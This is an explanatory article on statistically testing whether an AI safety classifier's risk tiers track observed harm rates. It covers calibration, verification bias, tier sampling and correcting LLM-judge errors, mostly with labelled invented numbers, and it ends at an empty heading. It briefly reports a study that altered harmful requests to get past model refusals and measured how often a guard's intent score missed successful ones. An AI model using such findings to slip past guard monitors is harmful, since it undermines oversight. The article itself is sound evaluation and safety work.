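# Testing whether a safety classifier's risk ranking tracks observed harm rates

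## What a risk ranking claims

A safety classifier, or guard model, gives a prompt, a response or a whole conversation a risk score, which is a number for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers between the user and the language model to block some messages, send others to a human reviewer and let the rest through. A risk tier is a group of cases with similar scores, and the tiers run from lowest to highest risk.

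Anyone who sorts cases into risk tiers is claiming that higher tiers have higher harm rates. To test this, people or another model label a sample of the cases as harmful or harmless without seeing the scores. That label is the outcome, and a tier's harm rate is the share of its sampled cases with a harmful outcome. How steeply harm rates should rise from tier to tier, and whether the scores should equal them, depends on what the classifier's makers meant the score to express, which varies a good deal between makers.

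### From label to score to tier

A safety classifier's simplest output is a label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. Because the three labels are ordered, they already form a ranking with three tiers. To get a yes-or-no decision, the user picks either strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts them as safe.

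Many guards are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" as their answer. Before writing it, the model gives each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number called a logit, here z. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in turning the two logits into one score:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

For example, if the logits are 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. This is the probability of the word "unsafe" rather than "safe", not the probability of harm. The formula doesn't guarantee that 88 percent of the cases with this score turn out harmful.

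Commercial services often return a score for each type of harm. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, its service returns an overall flag and, for each harm category, a yes or no and a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the model's confidence. The guide also warns that customers may need to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores when the underlying model is upgraded, so a test of the scores applies only to the version tested.

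Other scales measure how severe the content is. Microsoft's content filters grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, with mild depictions in fiction at the low end and endorsements of serious harm at the top. Google's *Safety settings* distinguishes severity from probability using the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." A filter might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a service that returns both scores, and its sample output includes a response with a probability of 0.95 (high) and a severity of 0.43 (medium) for dangerous content.

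This matters for any test that records outcomes only as harmful or harmless. A tier of petty insults and a tier of death threats could both have a harm rate of 100 percent, and the severity scale that separates them would still be right.

Some scores mix the two ideas. Ding and colleagues' guard gives a severity score from 0 to 100, which they divide into five 20-point tiers from benign to extreme. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs three existing guards on the same requests and responses and maps their combined verdicts to five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. The paper's own model then assigns a probability to each level and reports 100 × (μ − 1) / 4, where μ is the probability-weighted average level. A case split evenly between levels 3 and 4 has μ = 3.5 and scores 62.5.

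A few classifiers are designed to estimate the probability of harm. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines risk as the chance that a partial answer will turn out unsafe if the model continues it, and sets its training targets by sampling continuations.

### Ranking, calibration and decision

Three claims about a score are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Ranking**, which statisticians call discrimination: cases with higher scores are harmful more often.
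- **Calibration**: the scores are right as probabilities, so that about 30 percent of the cases scored 0.30 are harmful.
- **Decision**: flagging every case at or above some threshold works well enough, given what false alarms and missed harms cost.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model can rank well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Their example is a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the patients in the same order, so measures that depend only on order, such as AUROC, would not change. But a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the advanced surgery she needs.

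Squaring the scores has a similar effect, and the arithmetic fits in a small table. All its numbers are invented.

| Conversations (invented) | Harmful | Harm rate | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Squaring the scores preserves their ranking, because the larger of two positive numbers also has the larger square, but it makes them poorly calibrated. The original scores predict 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 harmful conversations, which matches the invented labels, while the squared scores predict 0.4 + 2.5 + 6.4 = 9.3. Squaring also leads to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. A threshold of 0.50 catches 13 of the 15 harmful conversations before squaring and 8 after. Lowering it to 0.25 after squaring catches the other five again.

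Engineers also use transformations that preserve the order of scores to repair calibration. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds of flagging, log(p / (1 − p)), by one constant fitted on separate items. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, while the models' decisions and the order of the items by confidence did not change. Unlike squaring, dividing log-odds by a positive constant preserves the decisions because a score of 0.50 stays at 0.50. Better calibration after such a repair is therefore not evidence of a better ranking.

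A ranking can be more reliable for some pairs of cases than for others. Wang and colleagues report that the share of unsafe cases rises across all five of their levels, but they used those shares to form the levels, so part of the rise is built in. Their comparison with human judgement is more informative. Five annotators looked at 600 pairs of cases and picked the riskier one or called a tie. They agreed with the model's order in 96.6 percent of pairs when its scores were at least 50 points apart, but in only 34.4 percent when the gap was under 5 points, often because they called a tie. A ranking can therefore support the claim that tier 5 is riskier than tier 1 while giving little support to the claim that a case scored 61 is riskier than one scored 58.

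The decision claim also requires the user to choose where to draw the line between safe and unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, including a Qwen guard with the three labels described above. When "controversial" counted as safe, the guard caught 46.75 percent of the unsafe samples, and 89 percent of the samples it flagged were unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised the share of unsafe samples caught to 83.97 percent but lowered the share of correct flags to 69 percent. The guard's outputs were the same in both cases, but its rank by share of unsafe samples caught rose from tenth to first.

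The best threshold depends on the benefit of catching a harmful case, B, and the loss from a false alarm, C. Flagging a case with probability p of harm is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, that is, when p exceeds C / (B + C). Van Calster and colleagues give a surgical example, in which performing extensive surgery at a 10 percent risk of malignancy means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, so miscalibration can lead to bad decisions.

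The best classifier can also depend on how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. Hu compares moderators by the sum (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where π is the share of harmful content, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the share of harmful content that gets through, and λ the relative weight of a miss. OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 9.8 percent of benign items and missed 54.1 percent of harmful ones; for Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 18.6 and 8.7 percent. If 5 percent of content is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo has the lower sum, 0.12 against 0.18. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen has the lower sum, 0.22 against 0.36. OLMo also had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but that would not make it a good choice for a platform that cares mostly about misses.

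### An invented sample of 1,000 conversations

Suppose a company draws a random sample of 1,000 conversations from its chatbot's traffic, and reviewers who cannot see the classifier's scores label each one. The classifier gives only five scores, so all the conversations in a tier have the same score. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Tier (invented data) | Score | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
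|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| All | | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Because the sample is random, the 4 percent in the bottom row estimates the base rate, the harm rate over all the traffic. If the company had instead picked 200 conversations from each tier and found the same invented rates, the overall figure would have been 8 percent, which would reflect how the conversations were picked rather than how often harm occurs in the traffic.

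### Four statistical terms

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test checks against the data, usually that there is no effect. For the invented sample, it would be that every conversation has the same chance of being harmful, whatever its tier. We would then expect about 2 of the 50 conversations in tier 5 to be harmful, but 11 are.

The p-value measures how surprising such a gap would be. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were true. If each conversation independently had a 4 percent chance of harm, 11 or more out of 50 would be harmful about four times in a million. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because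 the calculation assumes that it is. A tiny p-value also doesn't show which assumption failed. If one user wrote all 11 harmful conversations in this example, the conversations are not independent, and the small p-value may be due to that user.

Trained people often misread statistical results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found misreadings in every group.

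A confidence interval gives a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the invented tier 5, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 35 percent for the harm rate. If the method's assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals it produces over many samples contain the true rate, but this doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it.

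The effect size is how much the harm rate differs between tiers. In the invented sample, tier 5's harm rate is 21 percentage points above tier 1's, or 22 times as high. P-values do not measure effect size. In two invented groups of 100,000 conversations each, with harm rates of 1.0 and 1.2 percent, the p-value would be below 0.0001, although the difference is only two conversations in a thousand.

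### Two puzzles in the invented table

Tier 4's score is twice tier 3's, but its observed harm rate is slightly lower, 7 percent against 8, which is the reverse of the classifier's ranking. The classifier may confuse the two tiers, the labels may be wrong, or 7 cases and 12 cases may be too few to tell which tier is riskier.

The other concerns calibration. The invented score is higher than the harm rate in every tier, and mostly far higher. For example, a score of 0.60 corresponds to a harm rate of 7 percent, and a score of 0.90 to 22 percent. If the scores are read as probabilities, they imply 188 harmful conversations, but the reviewers found 40. This mismatch is not a flaw if the makers meant the score to grade severity.

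A risk score becomes a claim about the probability of harm as soon as somebody uses it to set a threshold. Suppose a company accepts nine false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches, and so flags everything scored 0.10 or higher. In this invented example, it would flag tiers 2 to 5, which hold 600 conversations. Of these, 36 are harmful and 564 are false alarms, or nearly 16 false alarms for each harmful conversation caught. Only tier 5 has an observed harm rate above 10 percent.

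## Choosing the outcome and collecting labels

The count of 40 harmful conversations in the invented sample depends on what the company asked its reviewers to label. They could label what the user was trying to do, what the chatbot answered, or what happened afterwards. A user may ask for something dangerous and get a refusal, or get a dangerous answer and never act on it. The same score can therefore rank conversations well by one of these outcomes and badly by another.

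### Intent, response or damage

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how far a prompt's intent and the model's response can diverge. They trained a score to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using a language model's internal signals as it reads a prompt, before it writes anything. They then altered 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in ways meant to get past a model's refusals and had Llama-3.1-8B answer them. A guard model labelled the answers.

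The ranking measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, counting ties as half. A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5. The score reached 0.803 at telling the altered harmful requests from the altered harmless ones. Of the 100 harmful requests, 27 drew a harmful answer and 73 did not. The AUROC for ranking the 27 above the 73 was 0.220, with a 95 percent interval from 0.109 to 0.343. When one request from each group was paired, the one that drew a harmful answer had the lower score in about 78 percent of pairs.

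Luo and colleagues also calculated the effect of filtering requests by this score, with a threshold meant to block about 5 percent of harmless requests. The filter would have blocked 31 of the 73 failed attempts and 4 of the 27 successful ones, reducing the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. But among the harmful requests that got through, the share with a harmful answer would have risen from 27 to 35 percent, because most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

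The model's internal signals contained the missing information. A second score, trained on the same kind of signals with the answers as labels, reached an AUROC of 0.930.

The AUROC of 0.220 applies only to requests with harmful intent. In ordinary traffic, most requests are harmless and get harmless answers, so a score for intent could still rank harmful answers well above the average conversation. The result also depends on which model answers. When a Mistral model answered the same 100 requests, 70 of the answers were harmful and the score's AUROC was 0.491, close to chance. No person checked the labels. A second judge (a language model that labels outcomes in place of people) confirmed only 14 of the 27 successes, although the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

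Real-world damage matters most, but a company rarely learns of it, so most tests use the model's response as the outcome. Reviewers need a rule for what makes a response harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model complied, not whether its answer worked, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. A stricter rule would give a lower harm rate for the same responses. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, and note that a widely used test set includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

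For the invented sample, suppose a conversation counts as harmful if any of the chatbot's answers breaks the company's written policy. The harm rates then apply only to that policy, and a new policy would need new labels.

### Labelling what the classifier did not flag

Most conversations are harmless, so a company may be tempted to label only those the classifier flagged. In the invented sample, a threshold of 0.60 flags tiers 4 and 5. The table shows the effect of labeling only those tiers. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag.

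| Measure (invented data) | All tiers labelled | Only tiers 4 and 5 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found | 40 | 18 |
| Recall | 45% | 100% |
| Specificity | 86% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Leaving tier 1 conversations out of the labeled data raises measured recall to 100 percent, because the data cannot contain a harmful conversation that the classifier missed. It also lowers AUROC, making the classifier look mediocre, because it removes the comparisons with tier 1, most of which the classifier gets right.

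Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy when a scan looks abnormal, so they know much less about the patients whose scans looked normal. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias usually makes estimates of sensitivity (the medical word for recall) too high and estimates of specificity too low, as in the invented table. It is also easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26 percent had unrecognised verification bias.

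Selective labelling is also a problem in safety research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 6,642 human labels, all for answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. It found that other safety judges did only slightly better than a coin toss on these answers. This is good evidence about false alarms among flagged answers, but it does not show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The other judges would probably have scored better if the obvious refusals had been included.

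The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged cases too and scale up the results. Begg and Greenes developed the method for medical tests, and Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, a sensitivity of 91 percent. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives about 67 diseased patients among the 100 with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57 percent.

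This works only if, among patients with the same scan result, those who get a biopsy are as likely to have the disease as those who don't. A company that reviews unflagged conversations only after a user complains would break that condition and overestimate the harm rate in its low tiers.

The correction is also unreliable when reviewers find few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent if 2 of the 40 patients were diseased instead of 5, 87 percent if 1 was, and 100 percent if none were. They also simulated 5,000 patients with a true AUROC of 0.75 and verified about a tenth of them, mostly those with high test results. Five repetitions gave corrected AUROCs between 0.550 and 0.852. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 fully verified patients.

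The invented company would face the same difficulty. Suppose 22 of its 850 unflagged conversations are harmful, and it labels a random 100 of those 850 along with all 150 flagged conversations. If it found 3 harmful conversations in the random sample, it would estimate the classifier's recall at 41 percent, and if it found 2, at 51 percent. There is about a 6 percent chance that it would find none, and its estimate would then return to 100 percent even though it followed the right procedure.

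### Outcomes that blocking hides

If the company blocks tier 5 conversations before the chatbot answers, the 50 invented conversations in that tier have no answers to label. The tier's harm rate would be zero if they were all counted as harmless and 100 percent if they were all counted as harmful. Either figure would result from the blocking rule, not from anything a reviewer saw.

Luo and colleagues avoided this by generating an answer to every prompt with no filter in place, then working out what a filter would have stopped. A company can similarly record scores for a while without acting on them. If that is too risky, it can generate answers to a random share of the blocked prompts and show them only to reviewers. If it does neither, it can still test whether the scores track harmful intent, but it has no evidence about responses in the blocked tier.

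### Sampling by tier and weighting the results

A random sample of traffic puts most of the labelling effort where harm is rarest. In the invented sample of 1,000, tier 5 got only 50 labels, and the 95 percent interval for its harm rate ran from 13 to 35 percent. The company could instead use stratified sampling, drawing the same number of conversations from each tier. The next table assumes 200 conversations per tier, drawn from a larger pool of traffic, with the same harm rates as before.

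| Tier (invented data) | Share of traffic | Labelled | Harmful | Harm rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 30% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 200 | 16 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 200 | 14 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 200 | 44 | 22% | 1.1% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% (raw) | 4.0% (weighted) |

Multiplying each tier's harm rate by its share of traffic and adding the results gives the base rate of 4 percent, rather than the raw 8 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the biopsy example.

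Harm rates within a tier don't require weights, but any figure that pools the tiers does. At a threshold of 0.60, the correct recall is the weighted figure of 1.8 / 4.0, or 45 percent, whereas the unweighted calculation would give 58 out of 80, or 72.5 percent. The company therefore has to record how likely each conversation was to enter the sample, because the labels alone aren't enough to reconstruct the weights.

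With 200 labels, the interval for the hypothetical tier 5 narrows to about 17 to 28 percent. However, each label in tier 1 then has a large effect on the estimated base rate. One more harmful conversation there would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, eight times as much as one more in tier 5.

### Human labellers miss rare harms

People tend to overlook things they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10 percent of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones on average.

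Taking a majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse. Voting tends to correct errors when each labeller is right more often than not, but when the typical labeller is usually wrong, adding labellers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20 percent of the images to be labelled were cancerous. These were mixed with images whose answers were known, and people were told whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of these feedback images were cancerous, instead of 20 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses at the group level. When 20 percent of the feedback images were cancerous, groups of nine voting yes or no missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. When the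 researchers collected probabilities and recalibrated them, first for each person and then for the group, misses fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent.

These experiments used images rather than conversations, so the effect may differ in size for text. But a 4 percent base rate is lower than any rate they tested, so a company should expect labelers to miss some harmful conversations, and should plant known ones in the queue to measure how often this happens.

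If reviewers labelled one tier at a time, they would see almost no harm in tier 1 and might stop noticing it. Suppose they missed half of the harmful conversations in the invented tier 1 and a tenth of those in tier 5. The measured harm rates would be 0.5 and 19.8 percent, and a 22-fold difference would look 40-fold. Shuffling all the tiers into one queue prevents this.

### What a judge's errors do to harm rates

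Many companies and researchers use a judge because people are slow and expensive. Two numbers describe its errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it labels harmless. If the true harm rate is r, the judge reports

p = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Suppose an invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 in every tier.

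| Tier (invented data) | True harm rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 22% | 22.1% |

The measured harm rate in tier 5 hardly changes, because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Tier 1 has little harm to miss, so most of the judge's errors there are false alarms, and about three quarters of the conversations it labels harmful are harmless. The ratio of tier 5's measured harm rate to tier 1's falls from 22 to under 6. The invented classifier's AUROC would fall from 0.77 to 0.65, although the classifier itself has not changed.

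Accuracy of this kind is realistic for some tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two peer review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 (61 of 70) and its specificity was 0.968 (91 of 94). Judges of harm can be much less consistent. When Beyer and colleagues ran two common safety judges on about 5.27 million answers, the share that the judges labeled harmful differed by up to 25 percent for some kinds of attack.

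Accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If the top tiers are mostly violent content and the lower tiers are mostly bad financial advice, applying a single sensitivity estimate to all tiers will be wrong.

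### Correcting the rate with known error rates

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that solves the equation above for r:

r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented tier 1, the formula gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1 percent. For tier 5, it gives 0.1914 / 0.87, or 22 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judges' error rates.

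That uncertainty matters most in the lowest tier. If the company assumed a specificity of 0.98 for the invented judge, the corrected rate for tier 1 would be 2.1 percent. At 0.96 it would be negative, which analysts usually report as zero. The tier 5 rate would stay between 21 and 23 percent. Estimating specificity this precisely takes many labels. The peer-review study's 91 correct answers out of 94 give a 95 percent interval of about 91 to 99 percent.

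A judge that misses most harm makes the true harm rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents handling customers' transactions. With a sensitivity that low, a reported fault rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate between 29 and 56 percent, depending on the assumptions. In one part of the data the judge flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the fault rate there.

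### Correcting the rate with a sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's overall rate is from the human one on a random sample, and subtracts the difference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the steps, which look like this for an invented set of 4,500 conversations from tier 1:

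1. Pick 500 of the conversations at random. People and the judge both label these, and the judge alone labels the other 4,000.
2. Take the judge's rate on the 4,000. It flags 155, or 3.9 percent.
3. Compare judge and people on the 500. The judge flags 19 and people find 5 harmful, so the judge's rate is too high by 14 / 500, or 2.8 percentage points.
4. Subtract the difference: 3.9 − 2.8 = 1.1 percent.

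In the example, the human rate is 5 / 500, or 1 percent, and the judge's rate is slightly higher on the 4,000 than on the 500. A refinement called PPI++ adds only part of that difference to the human rate, after multiplying it by a weight, λ. The better the judge tracks people's labels, the larger λ should be.

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, but that does not make it worth using everywhere. Their formulas give the following standard errors (the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate) for the invented tier 1.

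| Method (invented tier 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0.44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.95 points |
| PPI | 0.83 points |
| PPI++ with λ of about 0.2 | 0.40 points |

Both plain corrections do worse than ignoring the judge's labels, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the real harms about three to one. PPI++ gives the labels little weight and does slightly better than ignoring them.

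Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a PPI++ estimate is worth:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab / N))

Here N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the number of cases the judge labelled, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. In tier 1 of the invented example, ρ² is 0.20 and the 500 human labels are worth about 610 without the judge. In tier 5, ρ² is 0.75 for the same judge, and 500 labels out of 4,500 would be worth about 1,500. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge below 0.2. By that rule, the company should use the judge in tier 5 and rely mainly on people in tier 1.

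All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers miss half of the harmful conversations, the corrected rate will be half the true rate.

### When judge and classifier share errors

So far the hypothetical judge has made errors at the same rate in every tier, which shrinks the differences between the tiers' reported harm rates. Errors that the judge shares with the classifier increase those differences. For example, if both react to alarming words, a novelist's question about poison gets a high score from the classifier and a "harmful" label from the judge, which raises the reported harm rate in a high-risk tier.

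In a hypothetical example, the true harm rate is 4 percent in every tier, so the classifier's risk ranking is worthless. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, but its specificity is 0.99 in tier 1 and 0.90 in tier 5, where the alarming words are. The measured harm rates would be 4.6 percent in tier 1 and 13.2 percent in tier 5, making tier 5 appear nearly three times as risky. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with a single specificity of 0.97 would widen the gap, giving rates of 1.8 and 11.7 percent, a more than sixfold difference.

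*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's error rates differed between the two language models being compared on biology questions. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how good a judge is. One judge's value was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler shows that the bias from such a mismatch grows as the denominator shrinks, and recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each group before sharing anything between them.

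Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

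Adding judges helps little if they tend to be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Switching to a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

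None of these studies paired a guard model with a judge of harm. But many guards are themselves language models, so it is reasonable to expect the guard and the judge to share errors, especially if the same model does both jobs.

Collecting human labels from every tier solves the problem in principle. In the invented example, PPI applied to tier 5 alone would measure the judge's 9.2-point overestimate there and subtract it. But correcting each group separately makes the estimates less precise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a judge's labels separately in two groups and got a 95 percent interval for the difference of −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to tell which group had the higher rate.

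Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand whenever researchers test a new attack or defence. This can expose a judge that constantly raises false alarms. But if 4 percent of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain about four harmful ones, which is too few to estimate the judge's miss rate, let alone compare it across tiers.

### Why high agreement does not make a judge safe to test with

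Researchers often check a judge against people on a small sample, report good agreement, and then run statistical tests on the judge's labels as if people had produced them. Arawjo simulated this practice with data in which the groups did not differ. Tests at the usual 5 percent level should then find a difference 5 percent of the time. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Yes-or-no labels were safer, but in one set-up a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37 percent of the time. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

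A likely explanation is that agreement averages over all cases, while a test compares groups. A judge that is slightly too harsh on one group can still agree with people on almost every case. If it is otherwise accurate, there is little noise to obscure this bias, and the test detects it as a real difference between groups.

Arawjo also gives an example in which six judges scored 860 real essays on four topics. Their average scores agreed fairly well with those of trained raters (kappa = 0.66). However, a test on the judges' scores found a difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.00019), while the raters' scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), mainly because the judges had been too generous to one topic. Using PPI with 30 human-scored essays per topic gave a p-value of 0.31. Over 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test found a difference 5 percent of the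 time.

A judge's bias can vary across risk tiers, just as it can across topics. If the judge labels slightly too many tier 5 cases as harmful, the test could produce a tiny p-value even when the classifier's ranking is unrelated to harm.

Arawjo advises correcting the judge's labels however good the agreement looks. People should label a random sample from every group, and nobody should use those cases to adjust the judge's instructions, because that would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The recommended minimum of 30 human labels per group is far too low for rare harms. If tier 1 has the invented harm rate of 1 percent, 30 conversations would contain no harm about three times in four. Arawjo's software, which also picks confidence intervals for small samples, does not yet include a corrected version of the chi-squared test, the standard test for a table of counts, so a company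 that wants to use that test on its risk tiers is better off with human labels.

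## Testing the table of risk tiers against harm counts

Once the company has the labels, it can count the harmful conversations in each tier and test whether the harm rates differ by more than chance would produce. The result depends partly on where and when someone set the boundaries between tiers.

### Choosing tiers before seeing the outcomes

The invented classifier gives only five scores, so each score can serve as a tier. Most classifiers give a continuous score that someone has to divide into tiers. Medical researchers also divide continuous risk factors, such as weight, into groups. Turner, Dobson and Pocock (2010), in *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, surveyed 58 articles that related a continuous risk factor to health. Fifty of the articles grouped the risk factor, mostly into three to five groups, and only 24 percent of those 50 considered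 other groupings.

The tier boundaries can be fixed thresholds, such as the scores at which the company already blocks a message or sends it to a reviewer. The tiers then match real decisions and mean the same thing from month to month, but some may hold very few conversations.

Quantiles avoid that by putting the same number of conversations in each tier, but they can hide the riskiest cases. If the invented company cut its 1,000 conversations into fifths by score, the top fifth would hold tiers 4 and 5 plus 50 conversations from tier 3. Its harm rate would be about 11 percent, which would mask the 22 percent rate in tier 5. The bottom two fifths would contain only tier 1 conversations with identical scores, so the line between them would be arbitrary. Bennette and Vickers (2012) argue in *Against quantiles* that quantiles are often inadequate for research on continuous variables.

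In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) accepts groups of equal size and groups with similar numbers of outcomes, because an analyst can specify either rule without examining the data. The second rule suits rare harms because it makes the low tiers wide and the high tiers narrow. A company could set these tier cutoffs using an earlier batch of labels, then test them on a new batch.

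Two tiers are usually too few. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting at the median or another percentile chosen in advance does not bias the result, but a two-way split discards the most information. Two tiers also cannot show whether harm rises steadily or only at the top.

Choosing cutpoints after seeing the outcomes is a much more serious problem. Some cancer researchers tried every possible cutpoint on a tumour marker and reported the one with the smallest p-value. Altman (1998) warns in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* that this method finds a difference about 40 percent of the time when there is none, instead of the nominal 5 percent. A reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a corrected value of about 0.05. When Altman corrected two p-values from a breast cancer study, 0.0224 became 0.29 and 0.0028 became 0.06.

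Merging tiers after seeing the harm rates can also mislead readers. In the invented data, tier 4 has a lower harm rate than tier 3. Merging them would produce one tier with 19 harmful conversations out of 250. The harm rates would then be 1, 2, 7.6 and 22 percent, rising at every step, and a reader couldn't tell that the original tiers 3 and 4 were out of order. The company should write down its tiers before anyone joins the labels to the scores.

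### Expected counts and the chi-square test

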